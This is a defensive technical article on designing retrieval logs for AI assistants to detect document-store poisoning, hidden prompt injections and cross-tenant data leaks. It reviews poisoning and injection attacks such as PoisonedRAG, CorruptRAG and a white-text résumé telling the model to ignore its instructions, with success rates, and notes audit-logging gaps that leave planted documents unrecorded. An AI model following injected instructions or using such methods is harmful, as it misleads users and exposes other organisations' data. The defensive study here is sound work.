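# Monitoring retrieval logs to detect poisoning, flagged content and cross-tenant access in deployed AI assistants

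## What is a retrieval log, and which attacks leave traces in it?

In an AI assistant built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant text from a document store and gives it to the language model along with the user's question. This lets the assistant answer from material that wasn't in the model's training data, such as a company's price list, its contracts or last week's support tickets. A retrieval log records which pieces of text the software fetched for each request, where they came from, who owns them and what the system did with them.

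Security teams care about retrieval logs because the fetched text shapes the assistant's answer. Someone who can place a document in the store can change that answer without touching the model or the user's question, and an error in the access rules can expose one company's files to another company's staff. In both cases the text passes through the retrieval step, where the system can record the fetch. Attacks that don't use the store leave nothing distinctive in the log. For example, a user who bypasses a model's safety rules with a clever prompt may cause no unusual fetch.

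### The path of one question

Suppose a software firm sells a support assistant to several hundred shops. Each shop is a tenant, meaning a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from other tenants' data on the same system. A clerk at one shop asks, "How many days does a customer have to return a laptop?"

The firm's software prepared the documents for search before the clerk typed anything. Microsoft's guide to designing RAG systems describes this preparation in four steps. A pipeline first splits each document into chunks, which are the pieces that the system indexes, fetches and passes to the model as single units. It then adds metadata such as a title, a summary and keywords. Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting vectors that are close together. Finally, the pipeline saves the chunks, metadata and vectors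 in a search index. The shop's returns policy might become a dozen chunks, one of which gives the return period for electronics.

When the question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with the chunks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),f_T(T_i)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the two vectors and Sim measures how close they are, for example by their dot product. The search also has to respect permissions. Either the query carries the clerk's tenant identifier, so that only permitted chunks compete, or a filter strikes out forbidden chunks after the ranking. Some systems then run a reranker, a slower model that puts the remaining candidates in a better order. The k highest-ranked chunks, the top-k, go into the prompt beside the question (the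 experiments below set k at five or ten), and the model answers: thirty days.

An operator can write a log entry at several points on this path. An entry written at indexing can record who uploaded each chunk and when, which is hard to reconstruct later. The most natural point is the search call. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* recommends putting a single API in front of all the stores, so that no other code can query them directly, and having it keep access logs for audit. This API has to work out who is asking and which tenant's data they may see, so it has most of the information an entry needs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that software emits about its own operation, defines attributes for the query text and the retrieved documents, although its example includes only an identifier and a score for each document.

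The last useful point to log is the assembly of the prompt, which is important to record separately from the search. If the operator logs only the raw search results, a chunk that the permission filter removed will look like a leak. A log of only the final prompt won't show that the search returned a rival's contract and that only the filter kept it from the clerk.

### Three things that can go wrong

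Poisoning means planting or altering documents in the store so that the assistant gives answers an attacker wants. In the shop's case, somebody with access to a shared folder adds a page headed "Returns policy (updated)" that allows ninety days for laptops. The page is on topic and well written, so the search fetches it and the model may well repeat it. When the store is small, a single planted entry can reach a large share of users. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) found that after one rule was injected into a base of policy rules, about 85% of prompts retrieved at least one poisoned rule. The injected rule was 1.6% of the base, which implies only sixty or so rules in total. In a store of millions of chunks, a planted page competes with far more text, so its author has to aim it at particular questions.

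Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in fetched content, which the model may follow as if the user had given them. The standard example comes from *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a list of the main risks to language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. A job applicant uses white text on a white background in a résumé to tell the model, without the recruiter seeing, to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the candidate. Support tickets can be used in the same way. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration against the software company Atlassian in which an outsider files a ticket containing instructions, an employee asks an AI tool to deal with it, and the tool carries out the instructions with the employee's privileges. The tool received the ticket through a connector rather than an index search,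 so a log that covers only the index would have missed it.

The two categories overlap, since a planted document can contain both commands and false statements, but a monitor has to look for different signs of each. A command addressed to a model is out of place in a document such as a returns policy, and Zou and colleagues noted in 2024 that detectors could already catch injected instructions with few false alarms. A false statement, such as a wrong number in a plausible sentence, doesn't stand out from the surrounding text in this way.

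Out-of-tenant retrieval happens when a search fetches a chunk that the requesting user's tenant has no right to see. For example, the clerk asks about laptops, and the search returns a chunk from another shop's supplier agreement. Asana, which makes project-management software, had a similar problem. UpGuard (2025) reports that on June 4, 2025, Asana identified a bug in its Model Context Protocol server that could have shown users information from other organisations' accounts. The protocol is a standard for connecting AI models to outside data. According to SANS NewsBites, the feature had been available since the beginning of May, and a logic flaw caused the bug.

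Retrieval log entries alone generally can't show whether an attacker was involved. Asana's bug involved no outside attacker, but an entry showing company A's chunk going to company B's user would look the same if an intruder had stolen a login. Poisoning is also hard to identify this way, because the ninety-day policy could be a forgery or a genuine policy from two years ago that nobody deleted. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) relies on this resemblance, using plainly written false passages to stand in for the outdated documents and conflicting policy versions that companies accumulate without any attacker. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to check who added the document, when they added it, and whether anyone at the shop had approved it.

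### From five planted texts to one

Most later work on the threat stems from *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues first posted in February 2024. The attacker picks a target question and a wrong answer, but cannot see the store or query the model. For the attack to work, a planted text must rank in the top-k for the target question (the retrieval condition) and lead the model to the wrong answer once it is in the prompt (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues therefore build each text by joining two parts, one for each condition. With five such texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of target questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

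The retrieval condition is the more important of the two for monitoring, because a planted text does harm only if the search fetches it, and the log records the identifier of every text fetched.

However, the 97% came from conditions that favored the attacker. Korn points out that when an attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, the planted texts can fill the whole context, leaving the model no legitimate text to compare them with. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted text per question. That text describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest data, which can lead the model to disregard the legitimate chunks retrieved with it.

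Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, then tested 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions was 62%, well below the original figure, probably because the model was different. The rate fell to 11% when the researchers added more texts containing the correct answer, and to 3% when they added still more, because the correct texts displaced the planted ones from the top five results. CorruptRAG remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. A store with several documents that state the returns period is therefore harder to poison than one with a single page on the subject, and many company stores are probably more like the second.

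The benchmark also tested two filters that look for abnormal text, one using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and the other using the size of the passage's vector. They left PoisonedRAG's success rate at 60% and 61%. TrustRAG, a defence that combines filtering with a check against the model's own knowledge, reduced it to 5% on this dataset.

Korn's comparison tested whether the assistant's design affects how often the attack succeeds. It used one planted document, 921 questions and the same model (GPT-5-mini) throughout. The table gives the share of questions on which the assistant gave the attacker's answer, counting only cases where it retrieved the planted text and had answered correctly without it.

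| Design | How it uses the store | Plain false passage | CorruptRAG passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ten chunks, one call to the model | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | The model searches as often as it likes | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | One model per chunk, then rounds of argument | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | Code sifts about 2,600 chunks | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with an unpoisoned store, which makes its results hard to interpret. The recursive system did best, but it also saw hundreds of times more unpoisoned text than the standard system, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that extra text from better reasoning. The recursive system took a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 6.4 for the standard system.

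In Korn's results, the CorruptRAG passage reached the model on nearly every question in all four designs, but the share of wrong answers ranged from a quarter to four-fifths. A log entry therefore shows that a user's request was exposed to a bad document, but someone still has to check whether the answer was wrong. A log of only the first search would also be incomplete for two of the designs. The agentic system may run several searches for one question, and the recursive one loads every passage from any article it finds, so it can take in a planted document that its first search missed.

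Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tried five single-document attacks on eight models. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, produced the attacker's answer in 29% to 91% of cases, depending on the attack and the dataset. These rates somewhat overstate the attacks' success, since the test counts any response that contains the wrong answer, including one that mentions it only to reject it. Success rates can also mislead because defences stop some attacks but can introduce the attacker's answer themselves. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found this in *Prevented is Not Protected* by comparing answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence.

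*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attack begins by corrupting the store, but only 4 of the defence papers concentrate on protecting the store or tracing failures back to it. Many of the other defences look for text that stands out, whereas recent poisoned text is fluent and fits its surroundings. Xu and colleagues recommend relying more on where a text came from and how it behaves across many queries. An operator can see that behaviour only by keeping a record of many queries.

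### Preventing, detecting and investigating

A retrieval log does not stop anything. Prevention happens in the check on a document before it enters the index, in the permission filter, or in a rule that keeps a suspicious chunk out of the prompt. Such a rule may write to the log when it blocks a chunk.

Detection means noticing that something has got past those controls. A program or a person reads the log and sees that every question about returns suddenly retrieves the same new page, or that a chunk has crossed from one tenant to another. By then some clerks have probably had a wrong answer, but detection can shorten the exposure window, the time between the start of a fault or attack and its discovery. Investigation starts from a known bad answer and works back to the chunks behind it, which is called traceback. It also works forward from the ninety-day page to every clerk whose question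 fetched it, so that the shop can give those clerks the right answer.

OWASP's guidance follows roughly the same division. Three of its four recommendations (access control, validation of incoming data, and review of combined datasets) are mainly preventive. The fourth, a single sentence, advises operators to keep "detailed immutable logs of retrieval activities" so they can detect suspicious behaviour and respond promptly. Immutable means that nobody can change an entry after the system has written it, which matters if the intruder has administrator rights. The recommendation does not specify which fields a detailed log should contain or set a threshold for suspicious behaviour. An operator could claim to follow it by storing anything from a query and a list of document numbers to the full text, owner and origin of every chunk.

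## What should be recorded for each retrieved chunk?

An operator can choose which fields to record based on the faults it wants to find. To recognise a poisoned page, a hidden instruction or a leak, someone reading the log needs to know who asked, what text the search returned, where that text came from, how it ranked, and what the software then did with it. The invented entry below records these details for the clerk's question about laptops, on a day when the search fetched the planted page headed "Returns policy (updated)". It is in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and shows one of the ten chunks returned. The other nine would follow in the same list.

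```json
{
  "schema": "1.3",
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:07:22.418Z",
  "request": "req_7f3a91c2",
  "session": "ses_20b6e4",
  "user": "u_58213",
  "tenant": "shop_0412",
  "agent": "support-assistant/5.1",
  "search": 1,
  "query": "How many days does a customer have to return a laptop?",
  "filter": "tenant = shop_0412",
  "retriever": "hybrid-3.2",
  "index": "2026-11-30",
  "chunks": [
    {
      "doc": "doc_88172",
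      "chunk": 3,
      "version": 2,
      "sha256": "5e1c0b7a94d3f26e8a17c4b90d62ef35a8417b3cd9f0e6521b7c8da34f90e21b",
      "source": "sharepoint:/policies/returns-updated",
      "uploader": "u_60077",
      "ingested": "2026-11-28T09:15:03Z",
      "owner": "shop_0412",
      "label": "internal",
      "score": 0.871,
      "rank": 1,
      "rerank": 1,
      "permitted": true,
      "rule": "tenant-match/7",
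      "scan": {"detector": "injection-2.4", "result": "clear"},
      "in_prompt": true,
      "cited": true
    }
  ]
}
```

The first twelve fields describe the request, and the system writes them once. The seventeen inside the list repeat for every chunk.

### Who asked, and how the search ran

The time, user and tenant identify who asked the question and when. The tenant value has to come from the authenticated login, because a user can type any shop's name into a prompt. The session ID links the questions in one conversation. A chunk that the system fetches for the first question often stays in the model's context for the second, so a page retrieved at 14:07 can shape an answer at 14:20 even if the system ran no new search. When an assistant runs several searches for one question, the searches share a request ID but have different search numbers.

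Many assistants rewrite the user's words before searching, for example by turning "and laptops?" into a complete question. The log should contain the rewritten query, because the ranking depended on it, and ideally a pointer to the original message. An operator worried about personal data can instead store a hash of the query, a short fingerprint computed from its text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts in practice have different ones, so the operator can still count exact repeats. But "return a laptop" and "laptop returns" have unrelated hashes, so the operator can't tell whether a chunk is turning up for similar queries or unrelated ones. The operator needs that distinction to find a hub, which is a chunk that appears in the top-k for an unusually large number of unrelated queries.

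The filter field records the restriction that the software actually sent with the search. A filter that runs before ranking leaves no blocked chunks in the log to show that it was applied. If a software update drops the filter by mistake, many searches will still return the right shop's pages and look normal, but the filter field would be empty from the first request after the update.

### Why a document ID is not enough

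A document ID alone may not show what text the assistant retrieved. Suppose someone with editing rights changes thirty days to ninety in the shop's genuine returns policy on Monday, then changes it back on Wednesday. Every log entry that week has the same document ID, so an investigator who opens the document on Friday finds thirty days and may conclude that the model made up the ninety. If the editor deletes the document instead, the investigator can't use the ID to look up the text. Even if nobody edits the document, chunk 3 may be a different paragraph after the operator rebuilds the index with longer chunks.

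A version number solves the first of these problems if the source system increases it with every change, which not all sources do. A content hash (the sha256 field) doesn't depend on the source system, because the operator's software computes it from the text. The hash should cover the exact text that goes into the prompt, including any title or summary the pipeline added. Matching hashes also reveal when the same text appears under two IDs, as when an attacker re-uploads a page that an administrator removed.

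Adding one comma to a chunk completely changes its hash, so a slightly reworded copy won't match. Nobody can turn a hash back into text, so the operator also needs to save a copy of every version, filed under its hash. OpenInference, another set of logging conventions, has a field for the text in the log itself. *RETRIEVER Spans* (2026), a guide to its fields, lists the document's content as well as its ID. Logging the text is simpler to use but takes far more space.

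An investigator can see from the source, uploader and ingestion date in the example that user u_60077 added the page three days before the clerk's question, and can then ask that user about it.

The system should copy the document's owner and sensitivity label into the log entry at the time of the request, since both can change. If someone changes a page's label from "internal" to "confidential" in January, the December entries should still read "internal". The owner value must come from what the pipeline recorded when it indexed the document. If the system copied it from the requesting tenant instead, the two values would always match, and comparing them could never reveal a leak.

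### Scores and ranks

The entry for each chunk has to identify the retriever and the index build as well as the score. Vector search and keyword search produce scores on different scales, and a new embedding model shifts every score in the store. If the log omits the retriever and build, an operator who upgrades the embedding model could mistake the resulting change in top results across the store for an attack.

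The example has two ranks because the reranker can reorder the initial search results. If the search ranked a page fortieth and the reranker moved it to first, the page is in the prompt because of the reranker, so an engineer would look for the weakness there.

### Candidates, permitted chunks and the prompt

Suppose the search returns fifty candidate chunks for the clerk's question. The permission filter removes two that belong to another shop, the reranker sorts the remaining forty-eight, and the top ten go into the prompt. If the log uses a single label such as "retrieved", it might include all fifty chunks or only the ten in the prompt, depending on where a programmer put the logging call.

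Recording "permitted" and "in_prompt" separately helps engineers distinguish between faults. If both are false for a chunk from another shop, the model never received it. If "permitted" is false and "in_prompt" is true, the access check correctly rejected the chunk but it was still added to the prompt, perhaps because a second piece of code builds prompts from the unfiltered results. If "permitted" is true although the owner is another shop, either the access rule is wrong or the two shops have agreed to share documents. An engineer can use the recorded rule name and version to find the rule and read it.

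Recording candidates that rank too low to reach the model also helps detect poisoning. A planted page ranked fourteenth has not yet misled anyone, but it can move into the top ten if someone deletes a few genuine pages above it.

The entry should record the result of a content scan as "flagged", "not flagged" or "not scanned". It should also identify the detector and its version, since a new version may flag text that the old one passed. The "not scanned" value is needed because an entry may be logged before the scan has run. KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a published query for finding exposed data in Microsoft's Copilot records, checks both for policy hits and for a field called DLPEvaluationDeferred. DLP (data loss prevention) software looks for sensitive content. Going by the field's name, some records reach the log before that check has run, so a missing hit in such a record is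 not evidence that the content is clean.

The last field, "cited", is the weakest evidence in the entry. A model can draw on a chunk without citing it, and the chunk could contain a hidden instruction not to cite it. An operator should use "in_prompt" to work out who was exposed, and can use "cited" to decide which answers to check first.

### What existing products record

OpenTelemetry's definitions come from performance monitoring, where engineers want to know which step of a request was slow or failed. The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the conventions, lists the retrieval span among the changes in version 1.40. The definitions are still changing. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved everything on generative AI to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that this repository still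 had the status "Development" and no official release as of August 21.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only one attribute on every retrieval span, the name of the operation. The span must also have a data source ID where one applies. The list of retrieved documents and the query text are opt-in, so software that follows the convention leaves them out until the operator turns them on. With default settings, an engineer might learn from the span for the clerk's search only that it queried a certain data source, took 80 milliseconds and succeeded.

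When the operator turns the list on, each document should have at least an ID and a score. That wording lets the operator add a hash and an owner, although monitoring tools from other companies won't be set up to read them. The span also has an attribute called top_k, but OpenTelemetry describes it as a sampling setting, which normally means the number of words a model chooses among, so operators might not all use it to record the number of chunks. Existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format by default, so an operator may have to change a setting before any retrieval span appears.

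Microsoft automatically writes an audit record for Copilot, the assistant in its office software, when the customer has auditing switched on. The record is meant for compliance teams. According to Microsoft's documentation, its AccessedResources list has an item for each file, email or message that Copilot accessed. Each item includes the resource's ID, address (SiteUrl), name, type and sensitivity label ID (SensitivityLabelId), along with the kind of access, such as "read". Status shows whether the access succeeded or failed, and PolicyDetails can identify the policy that blocked or restricted it. XPIADetected is true when Microsoft's detector has found indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a "cross prompt injection attack", in the resource.

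Status and XPIADetected are recent additions, and neither appears in Microsoft's description of the record as it stood in November 2025. A search for injections over a longer period may find none in the early months because XPIADetected did not exist yet, which is a good reason to include a schema version in every entry. The record also omits the text of the prompt, and Microsoft refers administrators to a separate search tool for that.

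Two details of Microsoft's Copilot logs could mislead someone writing a detection rule. In Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, an example from a Word session has an empty AccessedResources list and records the user's open document under Contexts. A rule that reads only AccessedResources could therefore miss a poisoned document that the user had open. In the table where Microsoft's monitoring service stores these records, the TenantId column contains the ID of the logging workspace, and the customer's ID is in OrganizationId.

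Amazon Quick, an assistant from Amazon's cloud division AWS that can answer from company documents, uses a third design. According to AWS's *Monitoring Amazon Quick using CloudWatch Logs*, the chat log contains the full question and answer, but its only record of what Quick retrieved is a list of the resources the answer cited. In the sample entry, the cited resource has a type and a name but a null ID, perhaps because the file was an attachment. Customers have to set up the logs, and AWS does not supply events from before the setup.

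| Field | OpenTelemetry retrieval span | Copilot audit record | Amazon Quick chat log |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | None | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant making the request | None | OrganizationId | Account ID |
| Query | Text, opt-in | Message ID only | Full text |
| What it lists | Retrieved documents, opt-in | Accessed files, emails and messages | Cited resources |
| Version or content hash | None | None | None |
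| Source | Data source ID | SiteUrl | Type and name only |
| Uploader, ingestion date | None | None | None |
| Owner of the document | None | None | None |
| Sensitivity label | None | SensitivityLabelId | None |
| Score | Yes, opt-in | None | None |
| Permission decision | None | Status, PolicyDetails | Status of the whole request |
| Injection flag | None | XPIADetected | None |
| Separate mark for the prompt | None | None | None |
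| Cited in the answer | None | None | Yes |

For detecting poisoning, the most important missing fields are the version and hash. If someone edited a policy on Monday and restored it on Wednesday, none of these records would show the change. A Copilot customer could look for the edits among the file events in Microsoft's wider audit log. Amazon Quick has a second log that records whether each document was added, modified, unmodified or deleted at each synchronisation with a source. If Quick synchronised between the two edits, two "modified" entries would show which days were affected. The sample entries do not show who made the change. OpenTelemetry's IDs and scores are enough to work out how often each document is retrieved and how highly it ranks, while Copilot's IDs are enough only for the count. Quick's chat log would not record a poisoned page that the model used without citing.

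Only Copilot's record has a field for hidden instructions. The field is true or false and does not include the detector version, so a jump in flags caused by Microsoft updating its detector would look the same as one caused by more attacks.

Cross-tenant access is the hardest of the three problems to detect in these records, because none of them includes the tenant that owns the document. For Copilot, an analyst can often guess the owner from the document's address, since SharePoint addresses begin with an organisation's name. OpenTelemetry spans also omit the requesting tenant, so operators who rely on them have to add both fields.

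Developers who build their own assistant on Bedrock, another AWS service, must configure CloudTrail, the audit service, to log the calls that search a knowledge base, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. These calls are "data events", which are off by default and incur an extra charge, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering*, a detection rule published on detection.fyi, notes that the same applies to commands that add documents directly to a knowledge base or delete them. With default settings, someone could therefore plant a page with such a command, and users could retrieve it, without either event appearing in the audit trail. Customers can also turn on a separate ingestion log, which records each document's source address and the number of chunks the service created or deleted, according to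 AWS's *Observability for managed knowledge bases*.

### Web pages, tools and memory

The example entry is for a document that has an owner and is stored in an index the operator controls. Neither is true of a page from a web search. Its entry should list the owner as "public" rather than leave the field blank, so that a reader can tell the page from a private document whose owner the software failed to record. The entry also needs the final address after any redirects, the time of the fetch, the search service, and a hash of the text the model received.

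A saved copy matters more for web pages than for internal documents. The operator can't consult the site's version history, and a website can send different text to an AI system than to a person's browser, so a later visit is weak evidence of what the assistant read. For Copilot, Microsoft tells administrators to look for the value BingWebSearch in the record's list of plugins. This value shows that Copilot used the web but doesn't identify the pages it read.

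Text can also arrive through tool calls, as the support ticket did in the Atlassian demonstration. For each call, the log should record the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the result and the account whose credentials the tool used. The account matters because a tool with an administrator's login can fetch documents that the user cannot open, and the outside system will record the administrator as the reader.

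OpenTelemetry also has a "datastore" tool type for tools that query external data for retrieval-augmented tasks, so one developer may log a document search as a retrieval span and another may log the same search as a tool call. A monitor that reads only retrieval spans will miss searches logged as tool calls.

When one agent calls another, the user's identity can be lost. Palantir's *Session logging* describes how chatbots on its data platform address this. All entries from one execution share a trace ID and include the ID of the user who sent the message. They also identify the program that started the chain, so if chatbot A calls a function that calls chatbot B, B's entries still identify A. Bedrock's managed knowledge bases are less helpful here because AWS provides detailed traces only for the operation that searches once. For the operation that searches repeatedly, the listed metrics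 cover requests, errors and the number of rounds, but not the documents found in each round.

Long-term memory means notes that an assistant keeps between conversations, such as "this clerk prefers short answers". The model often writes these notes itself, so they have no human uploader. If the assistant reads a poisoned web page on Monday and saves a false statement from it, that statement can affect an answer on Friday, even if the system fetches no web page then. The uploader field for a memory therefore has to identify the session that produced it, so that an investigator can trace Friday's answer back to Monday's page.

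Latitude's *Memory* documents a monitoring product for AI agents that receives OpenTelemetry records of memory operations, including creating, updating, deleting and searching. The product saves the full new text at every write, links each change to the session in which it occurred, and records each read with the search query that matched. These records depend on the developer supplying the right attributes. Without the text, the product can show only that a change took place, and without the memory store's ID, it files the operation as unattributed.

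In Latitude's scheme, each user gets a separate memory store if the developer puts that user's ID in the store's name. If several users share a store, the latest write replaces the earlier text for all of them. A clerk at one shop could then receive a note from a conversation at another, and comparing owner and tenant would not catch this because the store has no single owner. The log should therefore record the store's name and the tenant of the session that wrote each note.

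### How much space the log takes

Without the line breaks and spaces that make it readable, the request part of the example takes about 330 bytes and the chunk about 420. A request with ten chunks therefore needs about 4.5 kilobytes. At 100,000 requests a day, the log grows by

$$100{,}000 \times (330 + 10 \times 420) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{8} \text{ bytes},$$

or 0.45 gigabytes a day and about 165 gigabytes a year. Copilot's records suggest a similar size. The sample item for one file in Microsoft's documentation is about 510 characters long, most of it identifiers and a web address, and a million such items would take 0.51 gigabytes. These figures leave out search indexes and backup copies, which add to the total, and compression, which reduces it considerably because the field names repeat in every entry.

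Other choices change the total much more than the exact set of fields does:

| What the operator logs | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chunks per request, as in the example | 0.45 GB | 165 GB |
| The same, plus the text of each chunk (2,000 bytes) | 2.5 GB | 900 GB |
| Fifty candidates per request, without text | 2.1 GB | 780 GB |

The easiest way to save space is to store each chunk's text once, filed under its hash, instead of logging the text at every retrieval. For a million chunks of 2,000 bytes each, this archive takes 2 gigabytes, the same as a single day of full-text logging. After that, a document adds to the archive only when it changes.

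Each chunk's source, uploader and ingestion date are better kept in the log than in a separate register of chunks. Moving them would shrink each chunk's log record by only about a quarter, which doesn't justify the risk. Someone may delete a document's register entries along with the document, and the old log entries would then no longer show where their chunks came from.

A reasonable compromise is to log every candidate chunk that the filter rejected or that reached the prompt, and to log the remaining candidates for only a sample of requests. Sampling whole requests, a common way to save space in performance monitoring, works badly here because a leak may happen only once, and an operator that keeps one request in a hundred will probably have no record of it.

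The estimate of ten chunks fits an assistant that searches once, but Korn's recursive design went through about 2,600 chunks per question. At 420 bytes per chunk, 100,000 questions a day would produce roughly 109 gigabytes of logs daily. An operator could write full records for the chunks that the model itself read and store only a 32-byte binary hash for each of the others. The hashes would take up between 8 and 9 gigabytes a day, in addition to the full records.

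## How does a log show that one tenant's data reached another?

A search ranks chunks by how well they match the question, and another company's document can match as well as the user's own. When the clerk asks how long a customer has to return a laptop, the returns policies of several hundred other shops are all close to the question, and the similarity score takes no account of who owns them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance–authorization gap, and point out that keyword search has it as much as vector search. They write the condition for secure retrieval as

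$$\{d \in D : \mathrm{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u,d) = \mathrm{permit}\},$$

where $D$ is the shared store, $q$ the query, $u$ the user, $\theta$ a relevance threshold and $P$ the access policy. A document has to be relevant enough, and the policy has to permit this user to read it. A system that takes the top-k uses a rank instead of a threshold, but the second half of the condition is the same.

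### The ownership check

An operator can test that second half from the log. For every chunk that went into a prompt, the owner must be among those whose documents the session's tenant could read at that moment. If $C$ is the set of chunks in the prompt, $t$ the tenant, $\tau$ the time and $R(t,\tau)$ the set of owners that $t$ may read at $\tau$, the number of violations is

$$V = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{owner}(c) \notin R(t,\tau)\right].$$

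In a database with one row per logged chunk, the check is a short query:

```sql
SELECT c.request, c.tenant, c.doc, c.owner
FROM log_chunks AS c
WHERE c.in_prompt
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM may_read AS m
    WHERE m.tenant = c.tenant
      AND m.owner  = c.owner
      AND c.time  >= m.valid_from
      AND c.time  <  m.valid_to);
```

The table `may_read` lists which tenant may read which owner's documents, and between which dates. Each tenant has a row for itself and one for "public". A chunk with a blank owner also appears in the results, as it should, because nobody can show that the tenant was allowed to read it.

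In a system that works correctly, $V$ is always zero, so a single violation is enough for an alert and the operator needs no baseline or threshold.

The dates matter because permissions change. Suppose two shops share a supplier's price list until the end of November, and the clerk's search still fetches it on December 1. This can easily happen in a system that stores permissions with each chunk because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, a policy change then means updating every chunk. The query above finds the violation. An auditor who compares the December log with the permissions in force in March could miss it or report sharing that was legitimate at the time.

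Few agent systems keep the history that such an audit needs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on AI agents with lasting memory, found almost no mechanisms for withdrawing permissions dynamically or for auditing whether a permission was current when the agent acted. Tracking when permissions end does seem feasible. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) tested a monitor for web applications that raised no false alarms on legitimate requests made before a permission ended and blocked every request made afterward.

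The check should cover every prompt, including those that needed no new search. Arceo and Narsing warn that old text can stay in a conversation without a new permission check at each turn, so a price list fetched at 23:50 on November 30 can still be in the prompt after midnight, when the clerk is no longer allowed to see it.

### How much a permission gate changes

Arceo and Narsing created three synthetic tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and gave each 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They then sent 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents, and counted a leak whenever the results included a chunk the user had no right to see. Another 90 probes contained prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a claim to be somebody else. They ran the tests with and without permission gating (an access check before the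 search and a filter on the chunks after it). They also varied whether the client's software or the server controlled the search.

| Probes | Leaked without gating | Leaked with gating |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cross-tenant questions | 98–100% | 0% |
| 90 injections, client in control | 80% | 0% |
| 90 injections, server in control | 62% | 0% |

The injections caused no more leaks than plain questions, because the leaks came from ordinary ranking, not from the model following injected instructions. The gate's check doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, so the injections couldn't bypass it either. The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 for a call to the login server, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. Gating in the client's software also reduced leaks to zero, but a compromised client can skip the gate, so Arceo and Narsing recommend enforcing it on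 the server.

The zeros depend on the stated assumptions that the login service maps every user to the right tenant, ownership labels don't change after ingestion, and the store applies its filters faithfully. Arceo and Narsing also assume that the model may leak anything it receives, so all the protection has to come before data reaches the model. The experiment used a mock login service and synthetic documents, which made the first three assumptions easy to meet. The result is good evidence that a correct gate works, but the experiment didn't measure how often real companies' gates are correct.

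The 98–100% figure also applies only to probes that deliberately ask for another tenant's material. In a separate test with artificial vectors that were nearly alike across tenants, ungated search leaked on 52% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 prompts when the search ignored permissions, and in none when it applied permissions before ranking.

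All these rates describe systems with no permission filter, a fault that ordinary testing should reveal quickly. A filter that fails occasionally is harder to notice. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated bugs in filters that run in application code, and two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked data. None did when the database itself enforced the restriction on each row. The 0.2% depends on which bugs they chose to simulate, but it is a more realistic leak rate to design a monitor for than 98%.

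### Leaks that pass the check

The ownership check compares two values in the log, and it finds nothing if both are wrong in the same way.

A cross-tenant leak is easiest to miss when the log copies the tenant value that the filter used. Suppose a coding error makes the software take the tenant from the previous request, so the clerk at shop_0412 searches as shop_0377. The filter admits shop_0377's chunks and the log records shop_0377 as the tenant, so the logged tenant matches the chunks' owner. To catch the leak, the monitor should ignore the logged tenant and look up the user in the login service's records. Those records list the clerk, u_58213, under shop_0412, which doesn't match the owner of the chunks.

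That lookup doesn't help when the session is tied to the wrong user. If the web server gives the clerk the session of an employee at shop_0377, the log contains that employee's ID, and the login service confirms that the employee works for shop_0377. Any trace of the fault is outside the retrieval log. For example, the web server's records may show one session moving to a new device and network address without a new login.

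The owner label can also be wrong from the start. If someone sets up a connector with the wrong customer number, the pipeline might file all of shop_0377's contracts under shop_0412. The filter and the check would then both treat the contracts as the clerk's own. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in web applications, where a request for another user's book looks valid and only the ownership record in the database reveals the problem. When a contract is mislabelled, the ownership record is wrong too, so checking it doesn't reveal the error.

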